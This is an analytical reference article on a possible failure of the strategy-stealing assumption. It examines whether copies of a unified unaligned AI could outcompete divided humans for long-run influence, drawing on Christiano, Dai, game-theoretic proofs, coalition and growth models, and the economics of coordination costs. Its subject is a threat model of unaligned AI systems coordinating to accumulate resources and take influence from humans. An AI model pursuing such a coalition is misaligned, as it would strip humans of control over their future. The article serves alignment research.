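# United unaligned AI against divided humans: a possible failure of the strategy-stealing assumption

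## The strategy-stealing assumption and where unity enters it

The strategy-stealing assumption holds that anything an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future is also open to a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI. An aligned AI tries to do what the person or group it acts for (its principal) wants. An unaligned AI pursues goals that no human principal gave it or would endorse. AI alignment researchers use the assumption to work out what would happen if some powerful AI systems served humans and others did not. It implies that humans who begin with most of the world's resources should end with most of the influence.

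The strategy-stealing assumption could fail if unaligned AI is more united than humans are. Copies of a single unaligned system may all pursue the same outcome and cooperate easily, while aligned assistants serve people who disagree with one another. The divided group could then get less done even with equal resources and equally good technology.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some two-player games, both sides have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game cannot have a guaranteed win. If a winning strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) uses the term similarly in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The aligned AI uses whatever procedure its rival used to find a plan, so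 it does not have to watch the rival and imitate it.

### The 1% and the 99%

Christiano starts from a simple case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources would end up serving human purposes. If humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and equally good at acquiring influence, nothing relevant would distinguish the AI from any of these groups, so by symmetry all 100 parties should expect the same share.

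Christiano takes the argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it for symmetric unit-sum games. In a unit-sum game, each player receives a share of zero or more, and the shares add up to 1. In a symmetric game, a player's share depends on what it and the others do but not on who it is, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. The shares may also depend on an unknown fact about the environment, and Taylor wanted guarantees that hold whatever that fact is. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions jointly, possibly at random.

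Taylor's Theorem 1 states that for any number of players and any margin, however small, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half the players can secure all but that margin of the expected shares. In the game constructed for the proof, each player names a number from 1 to k, and those who named the most popular number split everything. A majority coalition picks a number at random and all its members name it. Each outsider has one chance in k of naming the same number, so with a large k the outsiders get almost nothing. So no general strategy can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share in every such game.

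Theorem 2 applies to any coalition that contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1. Given the policies of everyone outside it, the coalition has a policy that yields at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is. With k = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the shares.

The proof treats everyone outside the majority coalition as a single opposing group, which can hold at most 1/k of the players. The majority has enough members to form k − 1 groups of the same size, perhaps with some players left over. Each of these groups independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the opposing group. By symmetry, all k groups have the same expected share. The shares sum to 1, so the opposing group's expected share is at most 1/k, and the majority gets the rest.

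This result gives the majority only its proportional share, and the majority has to know the opposing policy to copy it. Taylor also pointed out that the best way to gather resources depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location, so copying another agent has to mean copying how it turns circumstances into a plan. Taylor left open how anyone would work that out from the agent's policy.

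### How a bare majority can lose

The guarantee in Theorem 2 rises in steps, so a majority between steps can fall short of its proportional share. A coalition with 60% of the players meets the one-half threshold for k = 2 but not the two-thirds threshold for k = 3, so the theorem guarantees it only half.

A five-player game shows that nobody can improve on that figure. Each player chooses red or blue. Each player in the larger group pays 1, and the smaller group splits the money equally. If all five choose the same colour, no money moves. Now suppose two players form a pair against the other three, and one of the pair chooses red while the other chooses blue.

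- If the three all choose blue, four blues pay the lone red. The pair gains 4 and loses 1, for a net gain of 3.
- If the three split, say two blue and one red, three blues pay 1 each and the two reds collect 1.5 each. The pair gains 1.5 and loses 1, for a net gain of 0.5.

Swapping the colours changes nothing, so the three lose at least 0.5 between them, even if they see the pair's choices before choosing. Adding 1 to each player's payoff and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game, in which the three players' best result is exactly half the shares.

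Three players can copy the pair only once, and the third member lands in the larger group whichever colour it picks. Leftover players matter less as the majority grows relative to the minority, and at 99 to 1 there need be none. A second problem does not depend on this arithmetic. Two of the three do better by deserting the third than by standing with it. If they also choose one red and one blue, and share the proceeds only with each other, they gain 0.5 while the deserted player loses the full 1.

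### What the proof takes for granted

In Theorem 2, each group copies a joint policy. The opposing group may have agreed on a common number, a division of labour or a shared secret, and the members of a group that copies it have to do the same among themselves. The majority as a whole needs no such agreement, because its groups act independently of one another. Taylor saw this as an advantage, because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that required the whole majority to keep a common secret would be fragile. However, the proof still assumes that the members of each group act as one agent, and do so as well as the minority does.

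The number-naming game from Theorem 1 illustrates how much the ability to coordinate can matter. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000. Ten of them agree on a number, while the other ninety each choose one at random, so more than two or three of the ninety rarely name the same one. The ten win almost every time and collect about 99% of the shares. If the ninety instead form nine groups of ten, and each group agrees on a number, each of the ten groups expects a tenth of the shares. The rules, players and available moves are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the ninety can coordinate in groups of ten.

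The argument therefore assumes unity only within each copying group. In the 99-to-1 case, if people held resources equally, each of the 99 groups would contain more than 80 million people with different employers, governments and goals for the future. They would have to negotiate a common strategy, while copies of one AI system might have nothing to negotiate.

### Flexible influence

To apply beyond games, the argument needs a premise that Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, as with money, useful technology, strategic locations and a good reputation. Humans need this flexibility because they do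 not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wanted only paperclips would already know.

The assumption looks most plausible where influence comes from gathering resources. Christiano observes that an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does, except that the money goes into a different bank account. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, makes the same point with a utilitarian competing against a paperclip maximiser. The two behave identically until each spends what it has gathered. Other strategies are harder to copy. For example, a parliament with obscure rules might allow manoeuvres that help only one set of values.

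The assumption is attractive for alignment research because it sets an easier goal. Aligned AI would only have to keep pace with unaligned AI, rather than beat it, because humans start with a majority of resources. Christiano gives these "lowered goalposts" as an important part of the reason for thinking that researchers can solve alignment at all. The assumption's failures deserve attention because they are cases where keeping pace would not be enough.

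Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, but concludes that it is a good enough approximation to act on, provided one then thinks separately about how it could fail. Readers who answered a poll attached to the post were more sceptical. The 23 named respondents gave probabilities from 5% to 75% that the approximation is good enough, with a median of 28%. Carlsmith also judges that the assumption "may well be false in important ways". The failures listed in the talk involve matters such as moral scruples, human frailty and values that favour growth for its own sake, but not disunity, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make coordination easier.

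### The ninth failure

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The ninth is "short-term unity and coordination". Some long-term goals are easier than others to discuss, formalize or reason about, and AIs may be especially likely to have goals of this kind. Actors with such goals can agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together. People who are still working out what they want cannot do that, so they have to find some way of governing whatever their joint venture produces and trust that arrangement to hold up later. The unaligned AIs with their 1% might then form a very efficient coalition, while the humans fail to form 99 coalitions to match it.

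Lukas Finnveden, a commenter on the post, sorted the eleven failures by cause and put the ninth among those where some goals make influence easier to gather. Several others arise because the total value in the real world is not fixed, so threats to destroy value can be effective. The distinction matters for Taylor's theorem because the ninth failure would do harm even in a unit-sum game, where the theorem's formal conditions all hold. People could still be unable to carry out the joint policy used in the proof.

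Christiano argues that the damage is limited by how much efficiency a large coalition gains and by how well people who want flexible influence can govern what they hold in common. The first limit depends heavily on whether the gain compounds. Suppose influence is proportional to resources multiplied by efficiency. If a coalition with 1% of resources gets a one-time boost that makes it twice as efficient as everyone else, it ends up with about 2% of influence. If its resources instead grow by 10% a year relative to everyone else's, it matches the other 99% in about 48 years.

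Christiano is fairly relaxed about the second limit. He expects existing kinds of arrangement, from lotteries to votes on how resources may be used, to keep the problem small. A majority may also be able to stop a minority without copying its strategy. Wei Dai, the computer engineer whom Christiano credits with describing and emphasising this failure, was less sure. Dai replied that coordination could be hard, cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard, and said he was too uncertain to rule out either extreme.

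### From merging to copies

Dai (2008) had raised the underlying idea eleven years earlier in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. It began with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, the losses that arise when an agent's goals differ from those of whoever it acts for. Two AIs face the same choice, but they could build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, check its construction once, and hand over everything they own, which would leave no lasting agency cost. Dai concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

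Hanson had argued that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots, provided the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) replied that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. Dai also argued that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs, which some methods seem not to do. For example, a corrigible AI, one that lets its principal correct it, change it or shut it down, apparently could not merge with an AI that is not corrigible in the same way.

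In June of that year, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) made an argument that does not depend on merging. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Companies stop growing at some size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. A company staffed by copies of one AGI would avoid almost all the costs that come from differing values, so it could grow much larger. This would be true even if nobody could write the copies' goals as a formula. Dai's examples are aligned systems: a workforce of AGIs that all serve the chief executive, or a national economy run by an AGI that serves a supreme leader. Aligned AI can therefore benefit from unity too, as long as the copies answer to one person or to a group that already agrees, which the humans in Christiano's 99% do not.

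## The argument from unity, premise by premise

The argument that united AI could outdo divided humans is spread over several posts by Christiano and Dai, and neither of them set it out in steps. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Unaligned AI systems share a goal, because they are copies of one system or because different systems can merge their goals cheaply.
2. Agents that share a goal have much lower coordination costs, meaning what a group loses because its members must be informed, motivated, monitored and brought to agreement.
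3. Lower coordination costs give a group more influence for each unit of resources it holds, and the gain is greater for larger groups.
4. Aligned assistants inherit the disagreements of the people they serve, so humans miss the saving.
5. No form of governance and no joint defence closes the gap.

The conclusion is that humans end up with a smaller share of influence than the share of resources they started with.

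Someone who denies premise 1 expects unaligned systems to want different things and to bargain with one another much as people do. Someone who denies premise 2 thinks coordination is hard mostly because of things like distance and complexity, which hinder copies as much as people. Someone who denies premise 3 accepts that copies coordinate more easily but denies that this changes who holds influence. Someone who denies premise 4 thinks assistants with different principals can work together about as easily as copies can. Someone who denies premise 5 accepts that humans coordinate worse but expects institutions or a common effort against the minority to make up for it.

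Premises 1, 2 and 4 give the unaligned side an advantage in efficiency but don't determine how large that advantage is. Whether humans lose a fraction of a percent or nearly everything depends on how strongly influence grows with the size of a group that can act as one (premise 3).

Efficiency does not automatically bring influence. In the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked what countries compete on, since countries with inefficient economies don't disappear. Shah saw little reason to expect the most efficient arrangement to win out unless some process removes the less efficient ones, except under direct military competition. Dai answered that inefficient countries would survive but control a shrinking part of the world's resources, and so have little say in how the universe turns out. That answer is enough for premise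 3, because the strategy-stealing assumption is about shares of influence, and a group can stay rich and safe while losing most of its share over the long run.

### A model of coalition size

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and neither Christiano nor Dai proposed it. Suppose that a coalition with s percent of the world's resources produces s^a units of influence, where a is a fixed number. Each side's share of influence is its share of the total produced. If a is 1, influence is proportional to resources. If a is above 1, doubling a coalition's resources more than doubles the influence it produces, multiplying it by about 2.3 at a = 1.2, 2.8 at a = 1.5 and 4 at a = 2.

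Unaligned AI holds 1% and acts as one coalition, so it produces 1 unit whatever the value of a. Humans hold 99% and split into N equal coalitions. Each produces (99/N)^a, for a total of 99^a / N^(a−1). The two sides produce the same amount when N^(a−1) = 99^a. This takes 9,801 human coalitions at a = 2, about 970,000 at a = 1.5, and about 940 billion at a = 1.2, which is more than a hundred times the number of people alive.

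The AI side's share of influence then comes out as follows.

| Number of equal human groups | a = 1.2 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all human resources pooled) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 200 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 1 million | 6% | 50% | 99% |
| 8 billion (everyone acts alone) | 28% | 99% | over 99.99% |

With 99 groups, the model reproduces Taylor's symmetric case, and the AI keeps exactly its 1% however large the returns to size are. If each of the world's roughly 200 countries could act as one, even a = 2 would give the AI only one extra percentage point. Humans would lose heavily only if the groups that really act as one were much smaller than countries, perhaps the size of a firm or a household. Returns to size favor the largest coalition, which could be a human one. If humans pooled everything at a = 1.5, they would get about 99.9% of the influence,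 up from 99%.

Equal groups are also the worst case for humans at any given N. Suppose one human bloc holds 10% of the world's resources and acts as one, while the other 89% is so scattered that it produces nothing. At a = 1.5 the bloc still produces about 32 units against the AI's 1, which leaves the AI with about 3% of the influence. But nearly all the rest would belong to that bloc. People outside it would have lost their influence to other humans with aligned AI, and the total for "humans" would not show this.

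Christiano observes that an actor can gain influence by collaborating preferentially with those who share its values. Other people can copy this strategy only if their own values are just as common. In the model, people with common values and 1% of the world's resources can match the unaligned AI, while people with rarer values fall behind it.

The model leaves out trade and conflict, and it applies a single value of a to everything from one person's resources to almost the whole world's. It also treats each human group as perfectly united. N is therefore best read as an effective number of groups. Eight billion people who trade get some of the benefits of size without sharing a goal, so they count as far fewer than eight billion groups, while a country full of internal disputes counts as more than one.

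### When the advantage compounds

A more efficient coalition might also grow faster. In a second illustration made for this reference, human resources grow by a factor of G over some period while the AI's grow by a factor of G^r, where r is the ratio of the two growth rates. If the AI starts with 1 unit of resources and humans start with 99, the AI catches up when G^(r−1) = 99.

If the AI's resources grow twice as fast as human resources (r = 2), the AI catches up once human resources have grown 99-fold, which takes about 155 years at 3% a year. At r = 1.5, human resources have to grow 9,801-fold first, which takes about 310 years at the same rate. At r = 1.1, they have to grow by a factor of about 9 × 10¹⁹. A modest advantage in growth rate therefore matters little unless the economy becomes astronomically larger, though an economy that doubled every few weeks would reach any of these multiples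 much sooner.

Christiano has argued that some such gaps take effect very slowly. In a later discussion with the researcher Andrew Critch, he estimated that someone who saves 95% when the average is 99% would lose about half of their share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller in the simplest model, where everyone earns the same return and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. The 95% saver's wealth then grows at 95/99 of the average rate. It grows about 6,900-fold while the economy grows 10,000-fold, so the saver's share falls by about a third. Both losses are small compared with the economy's growth over the same period.

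This reassurance holds only if people save nearly all their income. In the same simple model, an AI that saves all its income has r of about 1.05 against humans who save 95%, and would catch up only after human wealth had grown by a factor with 38 digits. Against humans who save 25%, which Christiano gave as roughly the present worldwide rate, r is 4, and the AI catches up before human wealth has grown even fivefold. But these results come from differences in saving rates, and people who disagree about everything else can all save. Disunity itself slows human growth only if it lowers the return people earn on their savings.

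Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives reasons to expect differences in saving and returns to have more lasting effects once AI can do all work. In the past, when the rich accumulated machines faster than everyone else, each extra machine became less useful because there were too few workers to use it, so interest rates fell and wages rose. Full automation removes that correction, and persistent high savers then keep pulling ahead. Large fortunes also tend to earn higher returns. Trammell cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, probably because they could hire better managers and enter investments closed to small savers. A coalition with 1% of the world's resources would have this advantage over people who invest separately, but not over a human fund of the same size, and people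 can put money in a fund without agreeing on much else.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the case where an economy's size speeds up its growth. It assumes that AI lets an economy turn output into more labour, which makes more output. In its simplified model, output at time t is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant that all economies share. The growth rate is proportional to output, so the largest economy grows fastest and eventually produces almost everything. If the AI started with 1% and humans split the other 99% among more than 99 equal, closed economies, each human economy would start out smaller than the AI's, and the AI would eventually outgrow them all. In the static model, the AI drew level only if humans were split into thousands of groups or more.

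Trade changes that result because, as Forethought points out, countries that trade extensively with each other grow as one combined economy. The United States, with about 25% of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the rest traded among themselves, since a bloc would need to start with more than half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, but the same increase would take a coalition from 1% to only 8%. The human majority could therefore stay ahead of a small united minority by trading only with one another, and trading partners do not need a common goal.

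Unaligned AIs would need to stay together, and a shared goal could help them do so. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this second split may not trust the first bloc. Forethought suggests that a common ideology, credible commitments or a government could keep a bloc from splitting. Copies that all want the same outcome would have no motive to split.

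Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious objection to its own argument. A lagging country can copy what the leader had to discover, and to prevent this, the leader has to stop its own firms from making profitable sales abroad. Unity would also make copying easier to prevent. A reader of Dai's post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* quoted an earlier passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. Unaligned AI might then copy freely from humans while guarding its own discoveries, which would remove one way that laggards catch up.

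### Increasing returns in AI

The size of *a* in practice is partly an empirical question. The clearest source of increasing returns in AI is that a developer can train a model once and then run many copies of it. In *Train once, deploy many*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) note that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

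Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation starts from two assumptions. The first is that doubling the computing power used to run a given trained model doubles its output. The second is that the computing power used for training can be cut by a factor of x without changing output if the power used for running is multiplied by x^c. Together these imply that output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the computing power used to run the model and T is the power used to train it. Someone who doubles their stock of chips can double both I and T, which multiplies output by 2^(1+c). They put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, so twice the chips give about four times the output.

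This corresponds to a = 2 in the coalition model, where 9,801 human groups would be enough for the AI to draw level. But the exponent applies to computing power used to train and run a model, and the people who use the model do not have to share a goal. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) defines the cost of each deployment as the training cost divided by the number of deployments, plus the cost of running that deployment. Ten thousand firms with conflicting goals that rent the same model would therefore spread its training cost as thinly as ten thousand copies with a single goal. The paper therefore predicts that companies that provide a platform for others will benefit from scale alongside large firms.

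Common ownership still has some advantage. A developer that sells access must recover training costs through its prices, so it loses some customers who would have paid the running cost. A coalition that uses its own model can give every member access at the running cost. Large sellers may also gain power over their customers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that industries that rely heavily on AI will become more concentrated than others, because average costs fall as output rises. That would give a few human owners more influence and leave fewer effective human groups, with less equal sizes. In the coalition model, both changes weaken the unaligned AI's position.

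The same work cites a newspaper report on Medvi, an American telehealth start-up that was on track for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue with two employees. A company of two has very little internal disagreement to manage. If it can reach that scale with AI and services bought from others, small human groups can get many of the benefits of size through the market. But this is only one company, and we can't tell from its revenue how much of the work its suppliers did.

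Industry-wide figures are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Treating this as a return to scale would imply an exponent of about 1.6, but it would also count all of the year's improvements in software and chip design as effects of scale. Many of those improvements would have helped small users as much as large ones.

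### Where the returns run out

Erdil and Besiroglu do not expect the relationship to hold indefinitely. In practice, an AI's owner can trade computing power for training against computing power for running the model only over a few factors of ten. This limit alone does not end the increasing returns, because an owner who expands both together can keep the ratio between them within that range. But each task needs some minimum of computing power, so output per chip cannot rise forever. For example, a model needs at least about one arithmetic operation to produce a word. Beyond some amount of training, a model stops getting noticeably better at a given task, and from then on doubling the chips only doubles the output. The calculation also holds prices fixed, but a large increase in output would lower the price of what the AI produces.

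Research may yield less than proportional returns. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. How much a larger research effort achieves therefore depends on how well the work can be divided and coordinated and the results recombined. This limits what a large coalition gains from running more copies, but it can also hurt a divided majority. If human groups keep their findings secret, each has to repeat what the others have done, while a united coalition does the work once. If they publish, all of them can use each discovery, and they lose little by being separate.

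Extra copies of an AI also need other inputs, such as computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an economic model in which researchers and computing power can only partly replace each other. With computing power held fixed and one choice of numbers, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers speeds up progress in AI software only about 30-fold. By contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, as better AI does better research on AI. Whether an early advantage levels off or compounds depends partly on which of these two forces is stronger. Neither force depends on whether the researchers share a goal, so a human group with the same hardware could expect the same returns.

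*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against measuring AI capability by counting copies. Copies need energy, maintenance, permissions and local information. Their coordination may be unreliable, and they may all have the same weaknesses. Members that are more alike share more weaknesses, so this last problem is worse for a coalition of identical AIs than for a varied one.

At much larger scales, distance may limit increasing returns. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell suggested that increasing returns could continue until a single computer was as large as a planet, so that two separate halves of it would be worth much less than the whole. Communication across the galaxy's 100,000 light years is too slow for one mind to coordinate its parts, so returns would probably become constant at that scale. If so, unity would help most before and during early expansion into space, and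 much less once each side had spread across many stars. But by then, an early advantage could already have determined who owned what.

### Christiano's two limits

Christiano's two limits on the problem, the efficiency a large coalition gains and the quality of human governance, correspond to the two quantities in the coalition model. The efficiency gain is a, and better governance lowers the effective N, because people who can govern a joint venture well get the benefits of size without agreeing on how to use the proceeds. Either limit alone can be enough for humans to keep most of their influence. At a = 1.2, they keep about 72% even if every person acts alone. With 200 effective groups, they keep 98% even at a = 2. For values of a up to 2, humans lose half of their influence only if returns to size are substantial and humanity is split into nearly ten thousand groups or more.

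Christiano expects governance to improve because he thinks groups with diverse preferences will eventually approach efficient outcomes. His reasoning is that when an outcome is inefficient, some change would suit everyone better. Dai's doubts about coordination apply here too. Timing also matters in the growth model, because people who reach an efficient agreement only after the unaligned side has compounded its lead will have a smaller share to divide.

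Competition between countries may also make governance harder. In the discussion of his post on economies of scale, Dai quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who had written about software copies of human minds that sacrifice themselves for a common purpose. Shulman argued that a country that prohibited such workforces could suffer large economic losses, and that if economies doubled in weeks, a less restrictive rival might quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might then drop their own rules. Such a rule protects divided humans only if nearly all the important powers adopt it, which itself requires them to coordinate.

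All of these figures depend on humans starting with 99% of resources. In a comment on Christiano's post, Shah agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting among themselves would probably keep at least 99%, but was less sure how the world would reach that position. In the scenarios that worried Shah most, people deploy AI without having solved alignment, and unaligned AI ends up with most of the resources. The coalition model's results are very sensitive to the AI's starting share. At a = 1.5, an unaligned AI that starts with 10% draws level with humans if they are split into 729 groups, compared with about 970,000 groups if it starts with 1%. If it starts with half, any division among humans leaves them with less than the AI.

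## What conflicting interests cost a group

Premise 2, that a shared goal greatly reduces coordination costs, depends on how much of the cost of running a large group comes from members wanting different things. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai attributed nearly all of it to this. Fixed costs and network effects (a product becoming more useful as more people use it) favour larger companies, but coordination costs rise faster than headcount and eventually cancel the advantage. The costs Dai lists include monitoring and auditing, employees who pursue their own ends, money spent on proving one's worth, and deals that fail because one side knows something the other does not. Copies of one AGI would have no reason to hide anything from one another. Considering output alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy.

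Rohin Shah objected in the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that large companies also struggle because their plans are so large and complex. Shah had worked at some and found their plans hard to understand, despite not feeling at odds with the companies. Copies with identical goals would also have to explain such plans to one another. Dai replied that a company with fully loyal staff could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who stepped in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were a bigger problem than the others. Dai stayed somewhat unsure, because Robin Hanson had written that even agents with identical values can coordinate poorly.

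Economists have also struggled to explain why large firms are harder to run. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) traces the idea that larger firms are harder to manage as far back as Nicholas Kaldor's work in 1934. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs more than using the market. This does not explain why the internal cost should rise with size, and Coase still considered that question open in 1988. Alfred Marshall, an earlier economist, believed that large firms were cheaper to manage. Dai's claim therefore needs a mechanism, and economic theory offers several that can be compared directly with the case of a shared goal.

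### Shirking in teams

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in which everyone can see the total output but not who contributed what. Suppose n partners split their output equally, and a partner who supplies effort e adds e to the output at a personal cost of e²/2. The team does best when each partner supplies one unit, because beyond that, extra effort costs more than it adds. But each partner keeps only 1/n of any extra output, so each stops at an effort of 1/n. Ten partners could produce a surplus of 5 (an output of 10 minus effort costs of 5), but they produce only 0.95. Adding partners hardly helps, because the surplus is 1 − 1/(2n), which never reaches 1.

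Ten copies that all wanted the largest total surplus would each supply the full unit and produce 5 in total, but so would ten people who worked alone and kept what they made. People accept the losses from shirking only when working together brings a larger benefit. If they are free to stay apart, the most they can lose from conflicting interests is what they would have gained by acting jointly. Unity therefore gives no advantage in activities where size doesn't help, so premise 2 depends on the returns to size in premise 3.

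Dividing the output differently does not solve the problem, because no rule for sharing out exactly what the team produces can make full effort stable. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a proof. Suppose one of the ten partners works slightly less, so that output falls by a small amount d. The shirker saves about d in effort, so their pay must fall by at least d to deter them. Nobody knows who shirked, so everyone's pay must fall by d, or 10d in total, but the team has only d less to share.

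The team can solve this problem by letting an outsider keep part of the output. For example, an owner could pay each of the ten workers 0.9 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. Each worker then gains 0.4 from full effort after subtracting its cost, and the owner keeps 1. Holmstrom concluded that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships. But it also creates a new conflict, because an owner who secretly paid one worker to slack off could keep nearly the whole output. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that a team whose members dislike risk can sometimes do without the owner by agreeing to a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low.

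A well-designed contract might therefore prevent losses from shirking in a team of any size, as long as output depends only on effort. In Rasmusen and Zenger's model, an employer punishes the whole team if output falls below a threshold, but bad luck can also push output below it. Suppose one shirker lowers output by one standard deviation of the random variation in a single worker's output, each worker's luck is independent, and the employer sets each team's threshold to catch a single shirker half the time. The employer will then wrongly punish an honest person working alone 16% of the time, an honest team of four 31% of the time, and an honest team of 100 about 46% of the time, which is almost as often as if one member had shirked.

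This is one reason costs would rise with headcount. A large firm could avoid this by paying each small unit for its own results, but Rasmusen and Zenger doubt that this usually works, because a unit's results also depend on other units and on management. They expect large teams to accept lower effort and ability, or to pay for testing and supervision. They found that data from the 1979 Current Population Survey of American households were consistent with their model. This supports the prediction that costs rise with headcount, but it does not measure how much of a large firm's output is lost.

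### Vague reports

People can also withhold or distort what they know. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who makes a statement to a receiver. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Suppose a manager must choose a budget between 0 and 1. Only a subordinate knows the right figure, and until the subordinate speaks, the manager considers all figures equally likely. The manager wants the budget to match the right figure, while the subordinate wants it to be higher by b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen budget and the one it wants.

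The subordinate cannot credibly report exact figures. If the manager believed them, the subordinate would add b to each one. The manager would learn to subtract b, and the subordinate would then add more. Crawford and Sobel showed that the subordinate can credibly report only which of several ranges contains the figure. In this example, the number of ranges, N, must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, that allows three ranges: below about 0.13, from there to about 0.47, and above 0.47. The subordinate could still lie about the range, but can no longer exaggerate slightly. If the right figure is 0.12, the subordinate would like a budget of 0.17. An honest report leads the manager to choose about 0.07, the middle of the lowest range. Claiming the next range leads to 0.30, which is further from 0.17.

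Three vague messages still reduce the manager's average squared error by about 81% compared with having no report. With b = 0.01 the subordinate can use seven ranges, while with b = 0.25 or more the manager learns nothing. At b = 0 the subordinate can report the exact figure, as one copy could to another with the same goal.

The loss in this model depends on how far interests diverge, not on how many people work for the manager. The model also assumes the manager cannot check the report or punish a lie later. Real organisations do both, so some of their loss from conflicting interests comes from paying auditors rather than from bad decisions.

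### Hidden valuations

Trade raises a similar problem, because buyers gain by understating how much they value a good and sellers gain by overstating it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. They proved that if the possible valuations overlap, no voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

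In one worked example, a buyer and a seller each privately value an object at anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Two copies of an AI with a common goal could tell each other their valuations and trade whenever the buyer's was higher, for an average gain of 1/6. Under the best procedure for self-interested traders, the object changes hands only if the buyer's valuation is higher by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, or about 84% of what is possible. The traders miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals, the ones with the least to gain.

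A simple procedure achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. A seller who values the object at 0.40 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.60 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss out on a joint gain of 0.20.

Other work suggests that the theorem may overstate the problem in practice. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient trade is possible if people are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that private information eliminates at most half the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's valuation.

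The loss also shrinks quickly as more people join the market. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, calculated that for the same evenly spread valuations, the best procedure loses 15.6% of the possible gains with one trader on each side, 5.6% with two and 0.7% with six. With more competitors, a trader who holds out for a better price is more likely to lose the deal to someone else. These figures assume trading rules tailored to the distribution of valuations, and real markets do not have such rules. If an official fixed the price in advance, traders would still lose about 13% with twelve on each side.

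In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no group decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them. They proved that, under mild conditions, the chance that the group agrees when a yes would be efficient falls towards zero as the group grows.

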